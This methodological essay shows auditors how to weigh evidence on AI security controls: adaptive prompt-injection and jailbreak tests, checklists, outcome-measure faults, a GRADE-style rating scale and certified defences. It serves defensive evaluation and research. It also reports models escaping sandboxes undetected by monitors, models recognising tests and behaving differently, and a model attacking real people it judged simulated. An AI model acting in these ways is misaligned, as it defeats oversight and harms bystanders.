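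By 2020, developers routinely tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences that had been tested this way and bypassed all of them. No single strategy would have defeated every one. When developers report an evaluation against adaptive attacks, an auditor therefore still has to check whether the attacks suited the defence.

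The two earlier counts are better evidence about defences in general than the third. Carlini and Wagner took the first papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took every defence at one conference that met their criteria, so neither team could pick easy targets. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate a range of strategies, so their count of thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for the field.

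### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

When researchers moved on to language models, many went back to testing their defences against fixed lists of attacks. Some of these defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some added protective instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on past attacks, some used a separate filter to screen the model's inputs or outputs, and some relied on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attack and also ran a competition for human attackers, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the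 defences.

Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office work and encounters planted text meant to redirect it. The results below are for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. In the adaptive search, a second model repeatedly rewrote the planted text based on what the agent did.

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
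|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect against the fixed attack, but the adaptive search got past MELON in 89% of scenarios. PIGuard did better against the search, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. Successful searches were usually short, with a median of between 13 and 46 attempts in every row.

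Other teams have found the same gap, though not always as wide. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts that Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed and best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, and on another it rose by 11.5 percentage points. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), success rose by 8 to 40 points once the attacker could try again. On one of the two models in that study, most of the rise remained even when the attacker never saw the responses, so repeated attempts alone accounted for much of it.

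Newer models resist prompt injection better but still fail. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 attempts and 66% when the attacker used the full budget.

The more promising results come from defences that do not depend on a model to recognise hostile text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets embedded in the system. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed. The only one that worked was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it and leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence for a narrow claim, because a program can check for a known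 secret far more easily than it can judge whether an agent should make a payment. For controls that limit what an agent may do, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test protocol in which the attacker knows the policy the control enforces.

### Nine questions to ask of a study

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a checklist for these studies, but warns that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that following them blindly will probably do harm. The same caution applies to the nine questions below. Each "no" is a reason to suspect that the result is wrong, and often shows in which direction.

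1. **Does the study state its threat model?** A *threat model* says what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the developer of a broken defence can always reply that the attackers cheated. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits in each developer's own paper, so that reply was not open to anyone.

2. **Did the testers adapt the attack to this defence?** A standard attack straight from an earlier paper may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with security, as the disrupted gradients did. Carlini and Wagner found that even an adapted attack could make a defence look much stronger than it was if the testers gave their program the most obvious goal instead of a well-chosen one.

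3. **How hard did the attacker try?** Gemini 4 Argon's 87% and 66% describe the same model under different budgets, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Some results also suggest a broken attack rather than a strong defence. Athalye and colleagues list several, such as an attacker with full access doing worse than one without it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), researchers plant adversarial examples that they know exist and check whether the attack finds them. If it can't, its failure elsewhere proves nothing.

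4. **Did people attack as well as programs?** On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the competitors in Nasr and colleagues' study collectively beat all 29, while the automated search beat 69% with up to 800 attempts each. The comparison flatters people, since it sets many competitors against a single run of the program. Of the three individuals who tried every scenario, one beat the program and two did worse. But people found attacks that the program missed.

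5. **Were the testers independent of the defence's developer?** Developers know their defence best and can often find its weaknesses quickly, but they have little reason to keep looking after the first attacks fail. When other researchers re-tested one image defence, they found only very small robustness, as they report in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). Outside testers have an interest too, because a broken defence makes a better paper than one that held.

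6. **Did the testers attack the same system without the defence?** AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence at all. Anyone who added a filter to that model and reported 0% would have shown nothing about the filter.

7. **What did the defence cost in normal use?** A filter that blocks every message stops every attack. On small colour photographs, two of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested could catch 70% of hostile images only by also rejecting 40% of harmless ones. For agents, the cost includes how often the system interrupts a person to ask for approval.

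8. **Did the researchers repeat the training?** Training involves chance, in the model's starting values and in the order of the data, so the same recipe can produce a well-protected model one day and a poorly protected one the next. If five runs gave success rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 60%, a paper based on the first run alone would mislead every reader. Repetition matters particularly in studies of backdoor removal, where the defence is itself a round of training. Automated attacks vary from run to run as well.

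9. **Did the researchers release their code?** *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* points out that readers have little chance of spotting a faulty evaluation from the paper alone. Carlini and Wagner released their code, as did Athalye and colleagues. The *Agent Swarms* researchers found it hard to compare their attack with earlier ones for lack of implementations they could reproduce.

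### Faults in outcome measures

A study can do well on all nine questions and still measure the wrong thing. In one challenge in Nasr and colleagues' competition, people tried to get past the MELON defence on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the defence, 11.1% of their submissions succeeded, and with it, 0.4% did. At least one competitor still got past MELON, as happened with the defence in every challenge. For a bank that would lose its customer records to one successful injection, the useful result is whether anybody succeeded and after how many attempts, rather than the share of submissions that succeeded.

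Averages over submissions also depend on who submits. In another challenge, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. This is probably because the two groups of submissions came from competitors of different skill, or because some competitors submitted variations of an attack that had already worked, rather than because the filter helped attackers.

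A success rate also depends on which runs are counted. In monitoring work published on 2 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, researchers had models try to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Over all runs, the rate is about 16% (0.45 × 0.36). The 45% is the better measure of the monitor, since it can't catch an escape that nobody attempts, while the 16% better reflects how often this model would escape unnoticed when told to.

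Most large studies also use a program or another model to judge whether each attack succeeded, and these judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge misses 20% of successful attacks and counts 5% of failed ones as successes. If 600 of 1,000 attacks on the undefended system succeed, the judge counts 500 successes (480 real and 20 errors). If the defence cuts the true number to 20, the judge counts 65 (16 real and 49 errors). The study would then report that the defence lowered the success rate by 43.5 percentage points, when the true reduction is 58.

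Errors by an automated judge become more serious when the attacker is also a program, because the attacker will learn to do whatever scores well. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked by hand that their attacks had not exploited the scoring, and had people rule on disputed competition entries. Similarly, in a study of cheating by models, AISI tested its automated monitor on examples that people had already identified, and reported the results as lower bounds because the monitor might miss some cases.

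Developers can also train a defence, directly or indirectly, for the test. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist template-style injections. On AgentDojo's fixed template, the training appears to cut attack success from 35% to 5%, but under the adaptive search, success falls only from 100% to 96%. This gap can arise without cheating, because attacks in public lists resemble one another. Auditors should give more weight to attacks that testers wrote after the defence was finished.

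### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may infer that the whole situation is a test, much as patients in a drug trial may guess that they are taking the real pill. This matters whenever the defence depends on the model's behaviour, for example when developers train it to ignore injected instructions or rely on its written reasoning to reveal what it is doing.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December publication, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. It is now typical for one advanced model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was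 being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

A model that considers whether it is in a test doesn't always conclude that it is, or act on the conclusion. The evidence on how this awareness affects behaviour is limited. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, in which one added line told the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). In its own audit, Anthropic connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of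 transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far behaviour changed, or in which direction.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better in order to pass, and Apollo Research (2026), a safety organisation, warns that more capable models will probably also hide their suspicion better. But a model may behave worse if it believes that no real person can get hurt. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the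 model thinks the situation is simulated.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model can easily tell it is being tested. Researchers can strengthen the evidence by making the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use, though newer models may be able to. Researchers can also run the same task with and without signs of a test and report the difference, as peralice did. An auditor reading a study of a recent model should look for at least one of these methods, and for the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested. A study with neither may have measured only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

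### A weak evaluation and a strong one

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested defences on six small open models. The researchers ran 74 prompts on each configuration, for a total of 2,220 tests. They took the prompts from Reddit, safety forums, code repositories and earlier papers.

This is a static test, so it can't show what happens once an attacker responds to the defence. The comparison with the undefended models is also unsound, because the researchers wrote new, more advanced prompts for the defended phase. If attack success fell from 40% to 30%, the defence might have reduced it by more than 10 percentage points had the prompts stayed the same. If success stayed at 40%, nobody could tell whether the defence had failed or had exactly offset the harder prompts. Running both sets of prompts on both the defended and undefended models would have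 separated the effect of the defence from that of the new prompts.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers also left out some models and kept only the configurations that ran reliably. But a company may install a defence that doesn't run reliably, and the results don't cover that case. The harder prompts bias the result against the defences, while the fixed list and the exclusions probably bias it in their favour. An auditor can't tell which bias is larger, so they shouldn't use the study to support claims about how well the defences work. They can still use it to show which public prompts got past small models in early 2026.

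*The Attacker Moves Second* does far better, though not on every question.

| Question | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Yes: three levels of access to the system, and an attacker with ample computing power |
| Adapted attack | Yes, chosen separately for each defence |
| Attacker effort | Yes: up to 800 attempts per scenario in the search, with the median number needed |
| People and programs | Yes: more than 500 competitors, with $20,000 in prizes |
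| Independence | Mostly |
| Undefended baseline | Yes, for the eight defences tested on AgentDojo |
| Cost in normal use | Yes, for the same eight |
| Repeated runs | No: one search per scenario, despite high variance between runs |
| Code for others to run | Doubtful, given the *Agent Swarms* researchers' difficulty |

The study is only partly independent because of what the team left out. Five of its members had helped design CaMeL, a defence in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. They excluded CaMeL and similar designs because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They disclose this, and add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. Still, the headline result that all twelve defences failed applies only to designs that this attack could in principle defeat.

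Single runs make smaller differences in attack success hard to interpret. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences make a model no more robust than it is undefended. That fits the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack success rate fell from 100% to 99% with spotlighting. For GPT-5 Mini it fell from 75% to 47%, which could be a real benefit or chance. Either way, the results contradict the original claims of near-zero attack success. The study's evidence is strongest against those claims, because the attacks succeeded so often and the team checked them by hand.

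### Are adaptive tests too harsh?

Developers sometimes object that few real attackers behave like a team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with a large computing budget, and that most copy an attack from a forum and give up when it fails. The objection has some merit. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker often wouldn't see, and they count a defence as broken even if the attack takes a full day on a cluster of specialised chips. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

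In an invented example, a bank's chatbot faces 1,000 attackers in a year. Of these, 990 paste in a published prompt, and ten adapt their attacks. Without a filter, 30% of the copied prompts and all ten adaptive attacks succeed, 307 in total. A filter that stops 99% of the copied prompts but only one of the ten adaptive attacks cuts the total to about 12. If each success only produces an embarrassing screenshot, the filter is well worth buying. If one success can empty customers' accounts, the filter does little to protect the bank, because nine of the ten adaptive attacks still succeed.

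The fair test of a defence depends on the threat model that the developer or the standard claims. For a claim that a filter stops prompts copied from public lists, a static test with recent lists is direct evidence, and an adaptive attack would test a different claim. But a claim that a system will "withstand adversarial AI attacks", as ETSI's standard puts it, covers attackers who adapt to the defence.

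A developer who chooses the narrower claim should also say how long it will hold, because adapting attacks to a defence is becoming easy. In several of the 2026 studies, the attackers were themselves language models, which can keep rewording a message for hours. Attackers also don't always need to know how the defence works. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

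Testers can partly answer the objection by reporting attack success at several levels of effort. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's red team needed minutes to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules, for one generation of models. For a later generation it needed several hours, about 40 times as long. Every system remained vulnerable, so a pass-or-fail test would have recorded no progress. Several hours of expert work would deter most people who copy prompts from forums, but would make little difference to a criminal group that expects to steal from bank accounts.

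## Rating the whole body of evidence for an AI control

A standards body considering whether to require a filter usually has several pieces of evidence and needs one rating for all of them. It may have a vendor's test with near-perfect results, two academic tests on small open models, a paper describing a successful attack on a similar filter and a few incident reports. For medical treatments, GRADE produces an overall rating of the evidence by setting a starting level based on the type of study, then lowering or raising it for stated reasons.

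The scale described here applies the same steps to AI controls. It is a proposal that no standards body uses, and nobody has measured whether two auditors would reach the same rating with it.

The four levels run from high to very low, as in GRADE. Each level represents how confident an auditor can be that the control reduces successful attacks by at least the smallest amount that matters, against the attacker and over the time span specified in the six-part question. A claim that a control prevents every attack doesn't need this rating, because one valid counterexample refutes it.

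### Starting high or starting low

There is a good argument for starting laboratory tests of AI controls at high certainty. Researchers can attack the same model with and without a filter, using the same prompts, which rules out the confounding that makes observational studies start at low. Medicine already starts some evidence other than randomised trials in people at high. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* does this for randomised animal experiments, and the Australian NHMRC guidance *Assessing certainty of evidence* does it for non-randomised trials.

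The argument for starting low is that the experimenter chooses the attacker, and a weak attacker makes the filter look more effective than it is. In a drug trial, the experimenter doesn't choose how strongly the disease resists treatment. Under this rule, evidence starts at low and gains one level if competent testers adapted their attack to the control, and another if an independent team did so and got similar results.

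Raters in medicine face a similar choice. Core GRADE starts observational studies at low because of confounding, whereas raters who use the ROBINS-I tool assess confounding as a form of bias. Guyatt and colleagues say the final ratings should be the same either way. The two rules for AI controls also mostly agree, provided that the "start high" rule lowers the rating by two levels when a claim covers adaptive attackers and nobody has tested the control against one.

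| Evidence for a filter | Start high | Start low |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lists of attacks only; the claim covers adaptive attackers | High − 2 = low | Low |
| Adaptive attack, but only by the filter's developer | High − 1 = moderate | Low + 1 = moderate |
| Adaptive attacks by independent teams, with similar results | High | Low + 2 = high |
| Fixed lists only; the claim covers only published prompts | High | Low |

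They differ in the last row. Starting high has an advantage here because a fixed list is direct evidence about published prompts, and starting low penalises the study for omitting an attacker that the claim doesn't mention. But an auditor who starts high and overlooks a weak attack will leave the rating too high, and many defences with near-perfect reported results have later failed. It is safer to start high and assume that the attack was not adaptive unless the study documents that it was.

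Comparisons between organisations that have a control and organisations that don't start at low. Reports with no comparison start at very low.

### The five domains

| Domain | Typical problem in AI security | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Testers used a broken attack, an unreliable judge or no undefended baseline | One level if studies with a serious fault carry most of the weight; two if every study has a fault that favours the control |
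| Indirectness | The system, control, attacker or outcome in the tests differs from the one in the claim | One level for a mismatch that could change the result; two for several, or if the claim covers adaptive attackers and no test used one |
| Inconsistency | Results differ between models or training set-ups for no known reason | One level if some results fall short of the smallest change that matters; two if some show no reduction |
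| Imprecision | The studies contain too few independent tests | One level if the 95% interval crosses the smallest change that matters; two if it also includes no reduction |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable tests may be missing | One level if all the favourable results come from the control's developer or seller |

The size of each deduction is a judgement, as in GRADE, and auditors should write down their reasons. The checklist for single studies provides most of the information they need to assess risk of bias.

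### Whether attacker adaptation needs its own domain

Weak attacks have misled readers of AI security research so often that adaptation could reasonably be a sixth domain. Readers would see it at once, and an auditor couldn't hide it in a general remark about bias. The drawback is that raters could deduct twice for one fault. Guyatt and colleagues criticise some tools for assessing bias on these grounds, because the tools include items that belong under indirectness or imprecision.

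The researchers who adapted GRADE to animal experiments also considered adding domains. They collected 59 criteria that other reviewers had used and fitted 44 of them into GRADE's existing eight reasons for lowering or raising a rating. The rest were duplicates or unrelated to certainty, so the researchers added no new reason for lowering a rating.

The existing domains also cover adaptation. If testers tried to adapt their attack but did it badly, the fault is bias. If they competently tested a fixed list of attacks but the claim covers adaptive attackers, the fault is indirectness. The same is true if attackers have learned new methods since the tests, much as the omicron variant made good antibody trials very indirect evidence. Each fault should lower the rating only once. The evidence table can still have a line naming the strongest attacker tested, so that readers can find it easily.

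### Other models, other triggers

Under the method for animal experiments, raters check indirectness by comparing the experiments with the laboratory question, then the laboratory with the clinic. The worked example concerns probiotics for acute pancreatitis. In three studies of 102 rats, the odds ratio for death was 0.54, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.22. The raters took off two levels for bias and imprecision. They took off another for indirectness, partly because some experimenters gave the probiotics before the animals fell ill, whereas doctors would give them to patients who were already ill. The final rating was very low.

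For a method that removes backdoors, the laboratory question might specify a small image classifier and a coloured square as the trigger. The auditor first checks that the experiments match that description, then judges how well the results apply to a company's language model. That model may be thousands of times larger, and its backdoor may respond to a topic or a date instead of a fixed pattern.

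In medicine, Guyatt and colleagues advise raters to ignore most ordinary differences between patients, such as age, because relative effects seldom vary with them. Nobody has shown that the effects of AI controls are as consistent across models, and in Nasr and colleagues' tests, spotlighting seemed to help one model much more than another. An auditor should therefore lower the evidence rating when a control has not been tested on the relevant type or size of model, unless there is a reason to expect the same result.

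Similar results across several model families would be one such reason, and a well-understood mechanism would be another. *Biological plausibility in environmental health systematic reviews* treats laboratory experiments as surrogates for the real situation and uses knowledge of the mechanism to judge how far the results carry over. A program that searches each response for a known password works the same way whichever model wrote the response, but the effect of an instruction to ignore hostile text depends on how each model processes it.

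Very indirect evidence is still worth reporting. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of guideline recommendations labelled "expert opinion", which found that most rested on indirect evidence. A standards body that requires a new control because a similar one worked against spam should say so and rate that evidence, even if the rating is very low.

### Conflicting results between training set-ups

A difference between models, such as size, can count as indirectness or inconsistency, depending on which models the studies tested. If a control is meant for large models but every study used small ones, the auditor can't check whether size matters and has to treat the difference as indirectness. The auditor can compare results by size if some studies used large models, and any conflict that remains unexplained is inconsistency.

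In a hypothetical example, six teams test a defence that involves retraining the model. Four use a low learning rate, so each training step changes the model only slightly, and attack success falls from 60% to 50%. The other two use a high rate, and attack success falls to 5%. If the auditor listed the learning rate as a possible explanation before reading the results, as Guyatt and colleagues advise for medical reviews, the auditor can rate the two groups separately, and the standard can specify the higher rate. An explanation that the auditor finds only after reading the results deserves less trust.

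That solution works only if the defender controls the setting. An attacker who supplies a backdoored model decides how to train it and will choose the set-up that the defence handles worst, so averaging over set-ups makes no sense. The auditor should rate the claim on the worst realistic set-up, or state which set-ups the claim covers.

A high I² can mislead even more easily here than in medicine, because AI tests can be so large that trivial differences between studies exceed what chance would explain. If two studies of 5,000 attempts each report success rates of 10% and 12%, I² is about 90%, even though the two results are practically the same against a baseline of 60%.

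### Missing studies and vendors' tests

Unpublished studies can bias the evidence in either direction. A company whose filter fails its own test has little reason to publish the result, which makes filters look better than they are. Researchers who fail to break a filter also have trouble publishing, which makes filters look worse. An auditor can sometimes correct for the missing favourable results by asking attack teams which attacks failed, but companies are less likely to describe their own failures.

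*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, assigns each control one of four levels of assurance. At L0 the control exists, and at L1 somebody has reviewed its design. At L2 its measured effectiveness meets thresholds fixed in advance, and at L3 an independent party has verified the measurements. A team that tests its own control can reach L2 at most. These levels apply to one control in one system, so they can't show whether controls of that kind work in general, but a rating of the whole body of evidence should have a similar cap. It should be no higher than moderate if only the developer or seller has reported favourable results.

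### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose testers send a filter 300 randomly chosen hostile messages and it stops them all. If the filter misses a share *p* of such messages, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound. *R-BED* compares the upper bound on a failure rate, rather than the observed rate, with the threshold.

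A miss rate of 1% can still be dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000, and testers would need about 30,000 trials without a miss to show it.

The 63% figure also depends on every attempt having the same chance of success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead let the chance vary between harmful requests. Suppose one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, so the average is still 1%. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, but one who tries all 100 requests is certain to succeed.

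The 1% bound and the 63% both describe messages drawn at random from the testers' pool, so neither covers an attacker who chooses inputs. If a filter misses only messages containing a string of characters found in one message in a million, 300 random trials will almost certainly not include such a message. The bound remains correct for random messages, but an attacker who finds the string can use it every time. According to NIST (2025), attackers who know nothing about a classifier's design can typically get past it with fewer than 1,000 queries. More random trials would narrow the interval but wouldn't solve this problem, so it belongs under indirectness.

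When a study compares attacks with and without a control, the auditor needs an interval for the difference. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed without a filter and 18 of 100 succeed with it, the reduction is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 24. If 10 points is the smallest change that matters, the interval includes it and the rating drops a level. With 1,000 attempts in each group at the same success rates, the interval would run from about 8 to 16 and still include 10. With 5,000, it would run from about 10.3 to 13.7. Automated attempts are easy to run, so researchers can often remove this doubt by running more of them.

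But the attack attempts have to be independent. Animal researchers face the same issue when several animals share a cage, because they may have to treat the cage as the unit of analysis. An auditor who sees 5,000 attempts on ten office scenarios may learn about little more than those ten scenarios. If the defence involves training, each training run is a unit, and 5,000 attacks on one trained model can't show how the next run will turn out.

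### Certified defences

Some defences against adversarial examples come with a mathematical proof. The best-known method for large image classifiers is *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes the original slightly, most of the noisy copies still look like ones the classifier might have received anyway, so the change can't overturn a large majority.

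Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. If the most common answer has a share of at least *p*A of the votes, no other answer has a share above *p*B, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)]

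Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value in the picture. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. A change of size 1.0 could alter one value by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

The proof makes no assumption about the classifier and covers every attack within the limit, including ones not yet invented. Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them from samples and uses conservative bounds. With enough samples, an auditor can rate the evidence for the narrow claim about one picture as high. Buyers care about wider claims, and the inference from the narrow claim to those can fail in several ways.

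The guarantee doesn't cover every picture. On ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and provably stable for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. The versions used for those radii classified 67% and 44% of pictures correctly when there was no attack.

The radius is also small in some respects. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by one brightness step would be invisible, but the change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. Rotating a picture can produce a far larger change that people would hardly notice. Real attackers don't keep to small changes. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 of these as adversarial, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

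Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a stable answer may be wrong. If an attacker has already altered a picture, the classifier may certify the attacker's answer. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to look for changes that fool the classifier, and that the word "guarantee" may lead companies to neglect other defences. They acknowledge that some security is better than none, but expect "security theatre" if users misunderstand the limits.

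Software can break a guarantee that is correct on paper, because the proof assumes exact numbers and computers round them. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a case in which the program certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. They also supplied a correction with almost no loss of speed. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported similar attacks on certified models, and its researchers knew of no certified system in use. Cullen and colleagues still described the technology as immature in 2025. Computation is one obstacle, since each certificate can take tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

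GRADE has a rule for combining such steps. Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, in *GRADE Guidelines 30*, apply GRADE to mathematical models that predict health outcomes. They limit the certainty across a model's inputs to the lowest rating of any input that noticeably affects the result. An auditor might apply the same rule to the claim that smoothing protects a phishing detector:

| Step in the argument | Certainty |
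|---|---|
| The theorem is correct | High |
| The estimated vote shares are reliable | High, with enough samples |
| The program matches the theorem | High with the corrected arithmetic, otherwise moderate |
| Attackers make only changes smaller than R | Very low |
| **The deployed detector resists attackers** | **Very low** |

Tests can't confirm a proof if the two measure the size of an attack differently. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector against changes of limited ℓ2 size, but tests it with attacks that limit the largest change to any single feature. The detector did better in every test than its certificate required. As the researchers note, the certificate and the tests cover different sets of attacks, so the results do not confirm the certificate.

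*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the theorem doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a picture's brightness can. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, instead changes random characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters of the hostile text have changed.

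Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that the attack success rate declined gradually and did not drop to zero. For one attack, their fitted curve puts the success rate at about 10% after ten changed characters and never falls below 4%. They propose a weaker assumption, that attacks fail with at least a stated probability, which users estimate from known attacks. This assumption fits the results better, but the guarantee now depends on the attacks sampled and on the attacker not adapting during the test. An auditor should rate the estimated probability like any other experimental result.

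### Incident and insurance data

Field data come from real attackers and real losses, unlike laboratory results, so they are useful for deciding which attackers to test against. The phishing detector's records, for example, show that criminals crop and blur images. But a count of attacks doesn't show what a control achieved. The identity-checking company ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to NIST. That figure includes only the attempts the company noticed, and there is no comparison with a service that lacked the checks.

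Companies with a given control also tend to have bigger security teams, so a lower breach rate may have another cause. As in GRADE, a large effect could raise the rating of such evidence above low if the comparison is otherwise sound. A company with many branches could produce better evidence by introducing a control in randomly chosen branches first, as a hospital system did with phishing lessons. Evidence from such a trial would start with a high rating.

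Insurers have a financial reason to learn which controls prevent losses, but they have not always collected the data. In *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), a study of how insurers set terms and handle claims, participants said insurers gathered little or no information between selling a policy and renewing it. Some insurers asked only whether the client's business had changed or the client had made a claim. One participant asked whether the listed controls were effective at all.

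Even complete incident records would need to cover many firms to show whether a control reduces breaches. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) draws on an analysis of 12,000 cyber incidents that found a data breach frequency of about 0.015 for information firms. If that is a yearly rate, about 15 in 1,000 of these firms suffer a breach each year. If a control halved that rate, researchers would need about 3,100 firms with the control and 3,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If only a tenth of breaches involved AI and the control halved only those, a study that counted just the AI breaches would need about 31,000 firms in each group.

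Data that others cannot inspect should not count toward a control's rating. Supporters of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of general security measures, said that the US State Department had validated them by checking whether they covered the 3,085 attacks it experienced in the 2009 fiscal year. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (2019) objects that nobody published the data. Even an accurate check of coverage would not show that the controls stop those attacks.

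### The objection that outcomes can't be compared

In *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, published in August 2026, Le (2026) reviewed 151 works and rated confidence in the findings as strong, moderate or limited. Le adopted GRADE's separation of evidence from recommendations and its practice of recording the reasons for each rating. But Le did not use GRADE's criteria for lowering a rating, because they "assume comparable outcome measures across studies". The works measured outcomes as different as detection accuracy, the time an intruder needed, an organisation's maturity and how useful staff found a tool. Le describes the resulting labels as structured editorial judgement.

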